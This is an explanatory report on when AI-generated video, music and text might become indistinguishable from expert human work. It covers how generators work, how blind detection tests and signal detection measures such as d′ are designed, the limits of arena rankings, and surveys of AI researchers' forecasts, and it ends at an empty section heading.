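# When AI-generated media will be indistinguishable from expert human work, and whether current methods are enough

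## What is being forecast, and how today's generators work

Generative media are images, audio, video and text that a trained model produces, usually from a written request. Researchers, film-makers and forecasters have tried for some years to predict when such work will match that of professionals. The claim that viewers can no longer spot an AI clip is easy to confuse with the claim that an AI can make a film as good as a studio's.

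People make both claims. 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, a Chinese trade article of October 2026, makes the first, describing generated video as hard to tell from video that people made by hand. The second is closer to what ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had in mind when it launched its video model Seedance 2.5 in July. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) describes users who no longer want a clip and now expect to finish "a creative work". The first claim could be true for years while the second stays false. The reverse is also conceivable, since an audience might recognise an AI film by its look and still prefer it.

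### The four parts of a milestone

A milestone can be checked only if it specifies the medium and length of the work, who judges it, how much of it people did, and what question the judge answers. Forecasters who name different dates may simply have defined the milestone differently.

Making a ninety-minute film takes more than generating 180 good thirty-second clips, because the clips also have to fit together. 智东西's *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026), a hands-on review of a new video model called MAGI-2, attributes the difficulty of real production to keeping people, places and props the same from shot to shot, joining up movements, and making the cuts follow the story. Tests on single clips don't measure any of these.

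The judge may be a layperson (someone with no professional training in the medium), an expert, or software. Software can identify AI-generated work even when no human can. For example, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, all videos from its Omni models carry an invisible watermark, SynthID, that anyone can check for in the Gemini app. Most of the serious argument concerns the expert milestone. A work is expert-indistinguishable when practitioners of the craft, judging blind, cannot tell it from professional human work better than chance.

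AI-generated works also differ in how much people contribute. In one-prompt generation, a person types a short request and receives a finished work, with nobody selecting or editing. In human-curated work, a model generates the parts, and people select, order or edit them. AI video has mostly been human-curated. In *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了*, a creator's trial of the video model Kling 4.0, 数字生命卡兹克 (2026) recalls the usual routine of generating a few seconds at a time, picking the good clips and splicing them together. 钛媒体 reports that some companies hired people to "draw cards", which meant cutting a script into 15-second shots and generating each one repeatedly until a take was usable. The same article quotes a brokerage's estimate that about 20% of first attempts used to succeed across the industry, compared with up to 90% with Seedance 2.0 in early 2026.

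Suppose a film takes 180 clips, and each has a 90% chance of being usable, independently of the rest. A person who can reject and retry clips needs about 200 takes. 智东西 reports a price of 15 yuan for a 30-second MAGI-2 clip, so the computing would cost about 3,000 yuan. A system that has to get all 180 right at the first attempt succeeds about six times in a billion. These figures are only illustrative, because real clips are not independent and a short-drama studio's standard for "usable" is some way below "expert-indistinguishable". But the same generator can be good enough for a version of the milestone that lets a person select clips, and far too unreliable for one that requires the system to get every clip right the first time.

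A single pass can also involve more human direction than the phrase "one prompt" suggests. ByteDance generated its demonstration of a Peking opera scene as one continuous take, with no editing afterward. The prompt directs the camera and three performers in blocks of a few seconds and refers to reference pictures for each performer.

Judges in an origin test decide whether a person or an AI made a work, while judges in a preference test choose the better of two works. The results can differ. Listeners may think a person made a dull AI-generated song, and voters may prefer an illustration that they all recognize as AI-generated. The public leaderboards that AI companies often quote are narrow preference tests. On Arena, visitors vote blind between two outputs that both come from AI models, so a model can lead the rankings without being compared with any professional's work. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜*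 (2026), a weekly digest of the scores, warns that they reflect users' subjective preference and do not measure absolute ability.

### How the generators work

Most of today's generators use diffusion or autoregression. Diffusion is the usual method for images and video, and is common for music and sound effects. Autoregression is the usual method for text, and some speech, music and image systems use it too.

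A diffusion model makes an image, sound or video by removing noise step by step. Its training starts from real examples. Take a picture x₀, draw random noise ε, and mix the two:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t runs from nearly 1, where the picture is almost clean, to nearly 0, where only static remains. The network receives the mixture x_t, the noise level t and a caption c, and has to predict the noise that went in. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so as to shrink the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖², over a huge number of pictures and all noise levels. (Many newer systems use a close relative called flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to picture.)

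To make a picture, the program starts from pure static, uses the network to predict which part is noise, removes a little of that noise, and repeats, often a few dozen times. Early steps set the layout, and later steps fill in textures such as skin or cloth. The prompt steers each step. In a common technique called guidance, the program runs the network once with the prompt and once without, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Stronger guidance makes pictures follow the prompt more closely and vary less.

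An autoregressive model produces a work piece by piece, each piece predicted from those before it. The pieces are called tokens; in text a token is a word or part of one. The model assigns a probability to a whole sequence by multiplying the steps:

p(x₁, …, x_n) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1})

Training raises the probability the model assigns to real sequences. To generate, the model draws a token, appends it, and predicts the next. For sound or images, a separate network first turns the recording or picture into a string of codes from a fixed list, and the model continues that string as it would a sentence.

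The two methods have different weaknesses on long pieces. Plain diffusion works on the entire piece at once and can revise any part of it until the last step, but the length has to be fixed at the start and the whole piece has to fit in memory. Autoregression can go on indefinitely, but it can't revise its earlier output, and a small mistake becomes part of the material from which the model predicts everything later. Neither training objective includes a term for whether a joke is funny or a scene is needed. Both reward likeness to the training data, and the rival camps disagree about how much skill a model can learn from likeness alone.

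### Video and its sound

Video adds the problem of size. Thirty seconds at 25 frames a second is 750 frames, which at 1080p (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) contain about 1.6 billion pixels. A first network compresses the video in height, width and time, and the program cuts the result into patches, each covering a small area over a short stretch of time. Openly published models typically compress video eightfold in height and width and fourfold in time, then use patches of two by two, which leaves about 1.5 million patches. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, then processes them. Every patch can draw on every other, which lets the model keep a coat the same blue from the first second to the last. This also keeps clips short, because doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs of patches unless engineers find a shortcut.

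In a video diffusion model, all the patches begin as noise and the network denoises them together. The same process can generate sound. The program compresses the audio into its own sequence and places it alongside the video patches, and the network denoises both at each step, so that a speaker's lips close on a "p". Older systems generated silent video and left the soundtrack to another program. ByteDance describes Seedance 2.5 as generating audio and video jointly. Sand.ai, the Chinese start-up that released MAGI-2 on 24 November, merges the streams further. *MAGI-2* (2026) describes one transformer that handles text, video and audio tokens as one continuous sequence.

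Anything longer than one pass requires extension, in which the model continues from the end of an existing clip. Extension resembles autoregressive generation, even when diffusion makes each clip, and has the same weakness. Continuity depends on how much earlier footage the model uses. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* gives this window as up to ten seconds, where previous models used only the final second. A face that left the picture eleven seconds ago is outside the window, so the model has to generate it afresh unless the user supplies a reference image. This is one source of drift, the gradual loss of a character, place or plot fact as a generated work gets longer.

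After the main training run, developers train the model further on chosen examples or human ratings, a stage called post-training. In the simplest form, engineers pick a small set of excellent clips and continue training on those. In another, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the generator's parameters are adjusted towards outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers give post-training a good part of the credit for recent progress. Runway (2025), the American video company, attributed the gains of its Gen-4.5 model to better post-training and more efficient use of data in the main run. A drawback for art is that training on ratings moves a model towards what most raters like, which can make its outputs more alike, a problem known as homogenisation. Where the raters are ordinary users, the model learns to produce what lay people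 prefer, and it is an open question whether that also moves it towards what experts admire.

### Video systems in late 2026

Sora, the OpenAI system that made text-to-video famous in 2024, no longer runs. Part of the demand then moved to Chinese platforms, as 杨 reported in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*. Sound is now standard, and clips usually last 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

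| Model and maker | Release in 2026 | Longest single pass | Picture | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5, ByteDance | 31 July | 30 seconds | 1080p | made jointly with the picture |
| Kling 4.0, Kuaishou | 15 October | 30 seconds | 10-bit HDR; 4K announced | stereo, with lip matching |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, Google | 5 November | 15 seconds | 360p or 720p, enlarged to 1080p or 4K | speech, with lip matching |
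| MAGI-2, Sand.ai | 24 November | 30 seconds | 1080p, with an upscaling stage | made jointly with the picture |

Users can extend a Seedance 2.5 clip over several rounds, to a few minutes. Kling 4.0 stops at two minutes, and its 4K output is still to come, according to *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出* (杨, 2026). Google's announcement, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026), gives 15 seconds for both generation and editing; the resolutions come from an automated news digest, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash extends video generation to 15 seconds* (AiSeek, 2026). "Enlarged" here means that a second stage adds detail to a smaller picture, so a 4K label is a poor guide to how much detail the model generated in the first place. The Chinese company Shengshu released Vidu Q4 Preview, which outputs 4K directly, on 8 October.

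Before MAGI-2 launched, 智东西 tested it on a 30-second scene of an astronaut calling a daughter on Earth. The suit, its arm badge, a baby photograph pegged beside the screen and a red sticker on the girl's forehead all stayed the same across several changes of framing. That consistency is impressive, but this was only one scene. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a mid-November comparison of four rival models, opens with daily users' complaints about a lead actor whose face changes in the next shot, noodles that twist implausibly, and shop signs full of garbled characters. The first complaint is about what happens between clips, so a longer clip only postpones the problem.

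Clip length seems to count for little on the leaderboards. DoNews reports that Omni 1.2 Flash took first place on two of Arena's boards when it came out, with half the clip length of its main rivals. Seedance 2.5 ranked seventh for video in the week of 9 to 15 November, one place below its predecessor, though a gap that small may be noise.

### Three routes from a clip to a film

People who expect AI to reach the harder milestones disagree about how it will get there. Some advocate scaling, which means using more compute, data and parameters with the same architecture and training objective. They expect larger versions of today's models to produce longer and better work.

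A second camp would leave the generators much as they are and build a production pipeline around them, in which a language model plans a work, calls generators for the parts, checks them and assembles the result. The software might write a script, set each character's appearance with reference images, generate the shots one by one, reject those in which a face has changed, and edit the rest together. It would also do the retrying that turned six chances in a billion into 200 takes. Parts of such a pipeline are already on sale. In November, gen-ai.news reported that Adobe had added an assistant to its editing program Premiere that carries out organising and assembly tasks from conversational instructions.

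Others think a new paradigm is needed, meaning a change of architecture, objective or learning signal that supplies an ability that scaling, standard post-training and pipelines do not. A network with a lasting memory of people and places would be a change of architecture. A world model, which predicts how a situation changes over time and in response to actions, might bring a change of objective. Training on how audiences respond to whole films would be a change of learning signal. Each would count as a new paradigm only if it supplied such an ability.

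That second half makes some models, such as MAGI-2, hard to classify. MAGI-2 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so only about 28 billion of its 480 billion parameters are active at a time. Conventional versions of this design send unpredictable amounts of data between chips, and at large sizes the chips spend time waiting for one another. Sand.ai's variant keeps this traffic constant by splitting each token into slices, each with its own set of sub-networks. The architecture is new, but according to *MAGI-2*, Sand.ai chose it more to let the hardware handle a bigger model than for any gain in modelling. By the definition above, this makes it a means of scaling. It would count as a new paradigm only if it could do something that a conventional network could not, given the same data and enough compute. Testing that would require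 training the conventional network too, which at this size would cost about as much as training MAGI-2 itself.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from scaling. Between a preview in August and the full model in November, Sand.ai made the network more than four times larger and roughly tripled the training data, but it also added targeted post-training and the upscaling stage. The model's average score in blind votes run by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, rose by about 152 points, which means voters should pick the newer model in about seven out of ten pairings.

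Generating sound and picture together is another borderline case. Networks that denoise both at once differ in architecture from those that made silent video, and lip movement improved. But the ability was not strictly new, because a pipeline could already add a voice and adjust the mouth afterwards, though less well. Pipelines are also becoming less visible to users. Kling 4.0 expands a user's prompt with what its makers call a director's thinking before it generates anything, so the user sees one prompt and one model, although planning software may have done part of the work.

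Both sides could therefore claim after the event to have been right. If a system makes a superb film in 2030, believers in scaling can credit its size, and believers in new paradigms can credit any component less than five years old. The disagreement is meaningful only if the believers in new paradigms say in advance which ability is missing, such as keeping the facts of a plot consistent for ninety minutes without a person or a separate program tracking them.

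## How a test of indistinguishability works

Finding out whether experts can tell AI work from human work requires an experiment. Its designer chooses the human works, the AI works and the judges, and decides what the judges see, how long they have and what they know beforehand. Each of these choices can change the result, even if the AI generator stays the same.

### Choosing the works and the judges

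The test starts with choosing the human works, and there is no single pool to draw them from. In *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of detecting AI text, Schnell (2026) points out that a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on the fifteenth draft of a paragraph do not write from one common distribution. Which human works are chosen can decide the outcome. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven widely used text detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written an average of 61% of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Another team built detectors for a single standardised exam and separated human from AI essays almost perfectly, with no sign of a penalty for non-native writers.

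Video studies face the same choice. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) compared AI clips with stock and archive footage on the same three broad themes: film, history and natural environments. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) matched the videos more closely, using 21 pairs in which the AI and human versions showed the same topic. Close matching stops judges from using subject matter as a clue. But a generator whose clips are indistinguishable from stock footage may still be far from producing a convincing feature film, so a test of the expert milestone needs professional work that the judges have not already seen.

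The next step is to select the AI samples. Sarfraz and colleagues had five designers generate several candidates for each condition and keep the best one. Xue and colleagues screened their AI videos for realism, then used a pilot test to cut 58 candidate videos, AI and human, to 42. Both procedures are reasonable for testing how convincing AI video can be, but they are much less informative about video generated from a single prompt. A fair report would include the number of candidates behind each AI sample, and ideally behind each human sample too, since professionals also discard most of their takes.

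The experts' craft should fit the work being tested, because a colourist and a screenwriter notice different faults. Sarfraz and colleagues recruited only people without professional experience in AI, computer graphics or video production, and Xue and colleagues recruited from the general US adult population, so both studies tested lay judges.

The milestone could concern either the average expert or the best one. Among the 973 people whom Xue and colleagues tested, individual scores ran from 22% to 100%. Much of that spread is luck. With only 18 videos each, people of identical skill would still have scores with a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with the 14 that the study found. If 20 experts each judge 20 works and all of them are guessing, the chance that at least one gets 15 or more right is about one in three. A test designer who thinks one judge is unusually skilled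 should therefore test that judge again on new works.

### Single works, pairs and d′

Judges can see one work at a time and label it AI or human, or see an AI work and a human work together and say which is which. Comparing the two formats requires a measure of the judges' skill that does not depend on the format. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, provides one.

The theory assumes that each work gives the judge some amount of evidence that an AI made it. The amount varies, but on average it is higher for AI works. The judge answers "AI" whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Response bias depends on where the judge puts the threshold. Two observed rates are enough to estimate both:

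d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The hit rate H is the share of AI works that the judge calls AI, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of human works that the judge calls AI. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the judge leans towards answering "human".

Accuracy alone can hide a difference in skill. Georgeson, in *Sensitivity and Bias*, a course text from the University of Birmingham, imagines doctors who get 80% of X-ray plates right, whether or not there is a tumour, and a machine that gets 98% right with tumours and 62% without. Both average 80%, but d′ is 1.68 for the doctors and 2.36 for the machine, which discriminates better but has a poorly placed threshold.

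An unbiased judge puts the threshold halfway between the two averages, at a distance of d′/2 from each. Writing Φ for the reverse of z (the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value), the probability of a right answer on a single work is

P(single) = Φ(d′/2)

With a pair, the judge picks whichever work gives more evidence of AI. The difference between the two amounts averages d′, and its standard deviation is √2, because two independent sources of variation add up. So

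P(pair) = Φ(d′/√2)

| d′ | Right on single works | Right on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.18 | 54% | 55% |
| 0.51 | 60% | 64% |
| 0.66 | 63% | 68% |
| 1.16 | 72% | 79% |
| 2.00 | 84% | 92% |

The single-work formula fits real data well. Xue and colleagues report an average d′ of 0.66 and a bias of only 0.02. From these values, the formula predicts 63% accuracy, and the participants scored 62.5%. The same people would probably have scored about 68% in a test with pairs, and a careless reader might have thought the higher score meant the generators were worse.

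We can estimate the effect of choosing samples in the same units. The best of five draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the person choosing could see exactly the cues that the judges use, keeping the most natural-looking of five clips would cancel a d′ of 1.16. Real choosers see only some of those cues, so the effect will be smaller, but it is still large enough that testing the best of five clips is different from testing the first attempt.

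Showing works in pairs stops judges from leaning towards "AI", since each pair contains exactly one AI work. Judges may lean towards the first or second position instead, as Landy notes in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, so the order has to vary at random. Sarfraz and colleagues call their test "forced choice", but they showed one clip at a time and asked whether it was real or AI. Georgeson warns about this mix-up, explaining that a choice between two labels for a single item is really a yes-no task and is fully open to response bias.

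### Time, tools and what the judges know

Sarfraz and colleagues let viewers replay each clip as often as they liked. Xue and colleagues looped each video and disabled the controls, so viewers could not pause on a suspicious frame. Replays help judges notice flaws they missed through inattention, but they don't help if the clip has no flaws. Both teams also removed the sound, which made sense when some generators still made silent video but left out any clues in voices or footsteps.

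A stricter test would let the judge make requests. Schnell contrasts the detector, which sees only a finished text, with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can choose each question based on the last answer. This extra freedom can never make the best possible judge worse. For a film, the judge might ask for another take of the same scene, or for the shot from the opposite angle. A generator could pass tests of finished work for years before it passed a test that allowed such requests.

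Whether the judges know that AI work is present can matter more than anything else on the list. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 recent detection studies, includes one in which people chatted with a partner and judged whether it was a machine. Accuracy was 85% when people were warned that the partner might be an AI chatbot and 52% when they were not. Only 21 people took part, so the exact figures are uncertain. But an unwarned person may never consider whether the partner is a machine, so the two conditions measure different things. An expert milestone should use warned judges, because the claim is that experts cannot tell the difference even when they try.

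The judges should also know what share of the works is AI. Landy gives the ideal threshold for a judge who cares only about being right, and its distance from the midpoint is

ln(P(human) / P(AI)) / d′

where the probabilities are the judge's beliefs before seeing the work. Because d′ is in the denominator, beliefs take over when the evidence is weak. Take a judge who believes that 60% of the works are AI. With a d′ of 1.16, the ideal policy is to call 82% of the AI works and 41% of the human works AI. With a d′ of 0.18, it is to call about 99% of everything AI. Real people move their thresholds less than this, Landy reports, though they do move them in the right direction. As generators improve, then, the raw rates in these tests will depend more and more on what the judges expected, and it will become riskier to quote a hit rate by itself.

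Results from a test in which half the samples are AI-made don't carry over directly to places where AI work is rare. Schnell gives the example of a detector that is right 95% of the time on both AI and human text. If half the texts are AI-written, 95% of the texts it flags as AI are flagged correctly, but if 1% are AI-written, only about 16% are flagged correctly.

### A worked example: when 43% is better than chance

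The study by Sarfraz and colleagues shows how easily people misread a hit rate, the share of AI clips that viewers recognise as AI. Eighty-seven viewers each judged 36 short clips, half of them real. Six of the AI clips came from text-to-video generation with Google's Veo 3, six from image-to-video generation, which animates a still picture, and six from outpainting, which extends a real clip beyond its original frame. Viewers recognised 43% of the text-to-video clips, 79% of the image-to-video clips and 49% of the outpainted ones. They correctly identified 64% of the real clips.

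Since there were two possible answers, 43% looks worse than a coin toss. But a coin toss is the wrong comparison. Viewers who were right about 64% of the real clips called the other 36% AI. If text-to-video clips had looked exactly like real footage, viewers would have called 36% of those AI as well. They called 43% AI, so they did slightly better than chance:

Text-to-video: d′ = z(0.43) − z(0.36) = −0.18 + 0.36 ≈ 0.18

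Image-to-video: d′ = z(0.79) − z(0.36) = 0.81 + 0.36 ≈ 1.16

The d′ for outpainting is about 0.33. An unbiased viewer with a d′ of 0.18 would be right 54% of the time, so text-to-video was close to indistinguishable for these viewers. Image-to-video was far from indistinguishable.

Viewers in the study leaned slightly towards answering "real", although the paper reports a general bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic. They answered "AI" to 36% of the real clips and, averaged across the three techniques, 57% of the AI clips, or about 47% of all clips. The reported bias does appear for natural environments, where viewers correctly identified only about 48% of the real clips.

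That same figure undermines a second finding. The paper describes outpainting as easiest to detect in environment clips, where viewers caught 61%. But viewers were more suspicious of environment clips in general and called about 52% of the real ones AI, so d′ was only about 0.23, lower than for outpainting as a whole.

The 0.18 also calls for some caution, because all 522 judgements of text-to-video clips concern the same six clips, each chosen as the best of several. Replacing one clip that 90% of viewers recognised as AI-generated with one that only 10% recognised would have lowered the average by 13 points and made d′ negative. The techniques also used different models, so the gap between 0.18 and 1.16 may be due as much to differences between Veo 3 and its rival as to whether the clips were generated from text or images.

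### The limit on any judge

A different result limits every possible judge, including software. Picture a list of all possible works, with the probability that human makers produce each one, P_H(x), and the probability that the AI does, P_A(x). The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV = ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The best possible judge knows both distributions and always names the likelier source. On any given work, that judge is wrong whenever the less likely source made it. Adding up those errors, with equal numbers of human and AI works, gives a maximum accuracy of

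1/2 + TV/2

as Schnell derives. If TV is 0.2, nobody can do better than 60% on single works, however well trained. The formula agrees with the earlier one: for two normal curves a distance d′ apart, TV equals 2Φ(d′/2) − 1, and the maximum comes out as Φ(d′/2).

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) also gives the bound in an equivalent form, in which a detector's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. Successful detection therefore sets a minimum for TV. The viewers in the video study caught 79% of image-to-video clips with a false-alarm rate of 36%, so, sampling error aside, the TV between those clips and the real footage is at least 0.43. When judges fail, TV can still have any value. For example, Google's invisible watermark pushes TV close to 1 for any program that can read the mark, but doesn't help a human viewer. "Expert-indistinguishable" therefore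 describes a generator and a group of judges together, and may no longer apply if the judges learn a new way to detect the generator's output.

### Why length helps the judge

Suppose a judge is right on 60% of single shots. That corresponds to a d′ of 0.507, according to the conversion table in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (2020). Now show the same judge a film of 100 shots, all from the same source. If the cues in the shots are independent, the evidence adds up 100-fold, while the random variation grows only by √100 = 10. Sensitivity therefore grows with the square root of the number of shots:

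d′(n shots) = d′ · √n = 0.507 × 10 = 5.07

An unbiased judge would then be right with probability Φ(2.53), or about 99%. Even a judge who just labelled each shot separately and went with the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

By the same calculation, a generator that limits a judge to 55% accuracy on a 100-shot film must limit the same judge to about 50.5% on single shots, which is a demanding standard. A model's output could seem indistinguishable from expert work in any test on clips and still be easy to spot at feature length.

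Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that if two distributions of text differ at all, a judge can tell them apart given enough independent samples. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions, so halving the distance quadruples the number the judge needs.

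But the shots in a film are not independent. A cinematographer who likes smooth, glossy light will make every shot look slightly artificial, and a hundred glossy shots tell the judge little more than ten. If the evidence from any two shots of a film has a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

d′(n shots) = d′ · √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If the correlation between shots is ρ = 0.1, a judge who sees 100 shots is right about 78% of the time, compared with 99% if the shots are independent. With ρ = 0.5, the judge is right 64% of the time, hardly better than with one shot. Adding more shots barely helps after that, because d′ for all the shots together can never exceed the single-shot d′ divided by √ρ. Chakraborty and colleagues also find that dependence raises the number of samples needed for text, where sentences on one topic resemble one another, though detection remains possible in their model.

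Their experiments, on text from GPT-2 and other outdated models, are better evidence that more text makes detection easier than of how much easier. Giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its area under the ROC curve from 73% to 97%. This measure equals the classifier's accuracy at picking out the AI sample when given one human sample and one AI sample. The square-root rule predicts about 81%, so something other than the extra text probably contributed, perhaps the way the researchers paired the passages and retrained the classifier on them.

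The formula leaves out cues that exist only between shots in a film, such as an actor's face gradually changing or a character forgetting a murder. These cues give a judge of long works evidence that no number of isolated clips would contain, and they help the judge even when the ordinary cues in generated and human work overlap heavily. But human judges also get tired and forget what they saw an hour ago, so only a test with long works can show how much real experts gain from length.

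### When judges fail to tell the difference

If judges score close to 50%, the obvious conclusion is that they can't tell. With a small test, that conclusion is weak. The 95% margin of error on 20 single judgements is

1.96 × √(0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.22

or 22 points either way. A judge who gets exactly half right might have a true accuracy anywhere from 28% to 72%. Nor would such a test catch a modest ability. A judge whose true accuracy is 60% has only about a one-in-eight chance of getting 15 or more right out of 20, which is roughly what it takes to beat chance at the usual 5% level. In the other seven cases the researcher would report no significant difference.

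Ramos shows how common the problem is. Of the 30 studies in the review, 17 concluded that people could not reliably beat chance, yet accuracy in those 17 was as high as 67%, in a study with six judges. Ramos recalculated the results as 34 estimates, using the number of judges as the sample size. Eight were clearly above 50% and one was clearly below. The other 25 were compatible with chance, but many were also compatible with a fair amount of skill, so they give weak support to the review's general conclusion that people can't reliably tell the difference.

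An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The researcher first fixes a margin that counts as "near enough to chance", say 5 points. The data then have to rule out both an accuracy of 45% or less and an accuracy of 55% or more, each at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of passing when the true accuracy is exactly 50%, the number of judgements is

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

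Here 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level, and 1.282 comes from the 80% power, with the remaining 20% split equally between the two sides. Tightening the margin from ten points to two raises the number of judgements needed from about 215 to more than 5,000.

Those 860 judgements have to be independent, but in practice they never quite are. Forty-three experts could provide them by judging 20 works each. But if answers from the same expert have a correlation of just 0.05, the 860 judgements carry about as much information as 440 independent ones. The works also need to be varied, because six text-to-video clips provide little evidence about Veo 3 in general. For feature films, collecting this many judgements is barely practical, since each one takes an expert an evening.

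Accuracy is also a risky measure for an equivalence test when judges see works one at a time. A very cautious expert with a d′ of 1 who labels only 1% of human works as AI will catch about 9% of AI works, for an overall accuracy of 54%. This is within the 5-point margin, although an unbiased judge with the same d′ would score 69%. Showing judges pairs of works avoids this problem, as does setting the margin on d′ itself. A 5-point margin for an unbiased judge of single works corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25.

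### Origin tests, preference tests and arenas

If the AI and human distributions were identical, the AI work would win half the pairs in a preference test, whatever the judges valued. But a 50% result doesn't show that the works are alike. For example, half the judges may love an AI film's look and the other half may hate it, while all of them may be able to tell that AI made it.

The two tests can conflict. Suppose that experts, judging blind, prefer the AI work in 70% of pairs. A judge with the same taste could then identify the AI work 70% of the time by picking the better one. So a generator that clearly surpasses professionals would stop being indistinguishable from them once judges learned that the better work was usually the AI's. Before they learn this, judges may assume that the better work is human. Ramos notes that assessors of application essays and research papers often took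 the AI-written ones for human work and also thought them better. Judges who make this assumption can score below 50% on an origin test. They can still tell the two kinds of work apart but label them the wrong way round, so an equivalence test has to rule out an accuracy of 45% as well as 55%.

Arena rankings are preference tests with no human work in them. In the Artificial Analysis Video Arena, as gen-ai.news reports, the votes become Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. The scores predict how often model A beats model B:

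P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The formula uses only the difference R_A − R_B. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would change no prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to others in the same pool. MAGI-2's gain of about 152 points over its August preview might have closed most of the gap to professional work or hardly any of it. If professionals' clips would beat the top model's nine times in ten, they would score about 380 points higher, but the published table would be the same whether or not that were true.

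Arena votes also can't reveal flaws that all the models share. If every model garbles shop signs, the signs don't affect which clip wins a vote, and scores can rise for years while the signs stay illegible. This hardly matters to someone choosing between generators, and gen-ai.news sensibly presents the scores as a buyer's guide, alongside the price per second. To compare the models with human work, an arena would have to include clips that professionals had made to the same prompts, anonymized like the rest. Even then, it would measure what visitors prefer in clips of half a minute or less, which differs from what a film editor would notice in ninety minutes.

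## Who expects what, and by when

Few forecasters have chosen a blind test with expert judges as their milestone. Most have chosen events that a newspaper could report, such as a place in the music charts or a film as good as a studio's. These are easier to bet on, but a chart position depends on marketing as well as music, and "as good as a studio's" doesn't specify who judges the film.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

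The longest series of forecasts comes from people who publish at the leading AI conferences. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues surveyed them in 2016, 2022 and 2023, keeping most of the questions the same. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of the 352 people who responded to the first survey. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports 738 responses to the second. For the third, in October 2023, the team added people who had published in four more venues and received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the people it reached.

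Each respondent saw only a few of the milestones, so the 2016 dates for songs and novels come from at most about 40 people. The final report on the later rounds, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), plots the dates for these milestones but doesn't give the figures. The preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2023 date for a song in the style of a given artist. A summary on the AI Impacts blog puts the bestseller at about 2030, and the news site The Decoder puts the previous round's date at about 2038. Scott Alexander's blog post *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the median answers from the first two rounds.

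| Milestone, in the survey's words | Survey | Answers | 50% date, averaged curve | 50% date, middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a song that is indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist" | 2016 | 41 | 2027 | 2026 |
| | 2022 | – | – | 2027 |
| | 2023 | about 250 | 2028 or earlier | – |
| A song "good enough to reach the US Top 40", as a complete audio file | 2016 | 38 | 2027 | 2026 |
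| | 2022 | – | – | 2029 |
| | 2023 | about 250 | 2028 to 2030 | – |
| A novel or short story "good enough" for the New York Times best-seller list | 2016 | 27 | 2049 | 2046 |
| | 2022 | – | about 2038 | 2032 |
| | 2023 | about 250 | about 2030 | – |

The 2023 range for a Top 40 song is inferred from the song's place in the chart of results, where it comes after fine-tuning a language model, which respondents expected by 2028, and before the bestseller.

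The artist's song is the only one of the three that resembles an origin test. Its wording gives the example of a song that "experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by Taylor Swift". The other two depend on what the public buys.

The expected date for that song hardly changed in seven years. Respondents in 2016 thought it was about eleven years off, and those in 2023 thought it was at most five years off. The expected date for a bestseller became nearly two decades earlier, and much of that shift came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared. Among respondents asked for dates, the expected wait for a bestseller fell by about 6 years, with a confidence interval from 2.4 to 9.7. The waits for the two song milestones fell by about two and a half years each, but those changes could be noise.

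The respondents know machine learning, but they aren't necessarily good judges of what sells books. The sample also underrepresents the companies that build the generators. When Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and nonrespondents, industry researchers were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the nonrespondents.

Respondents to the 2023 survey were also forecasting when a song would become feasible, rather than when one would be released. A task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". A song released in late 2027 could therefore show that the task was feasible in late 2026. If no such song appears, it may be because no laboratory chose to make one, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong.

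### Where the survey dates come from

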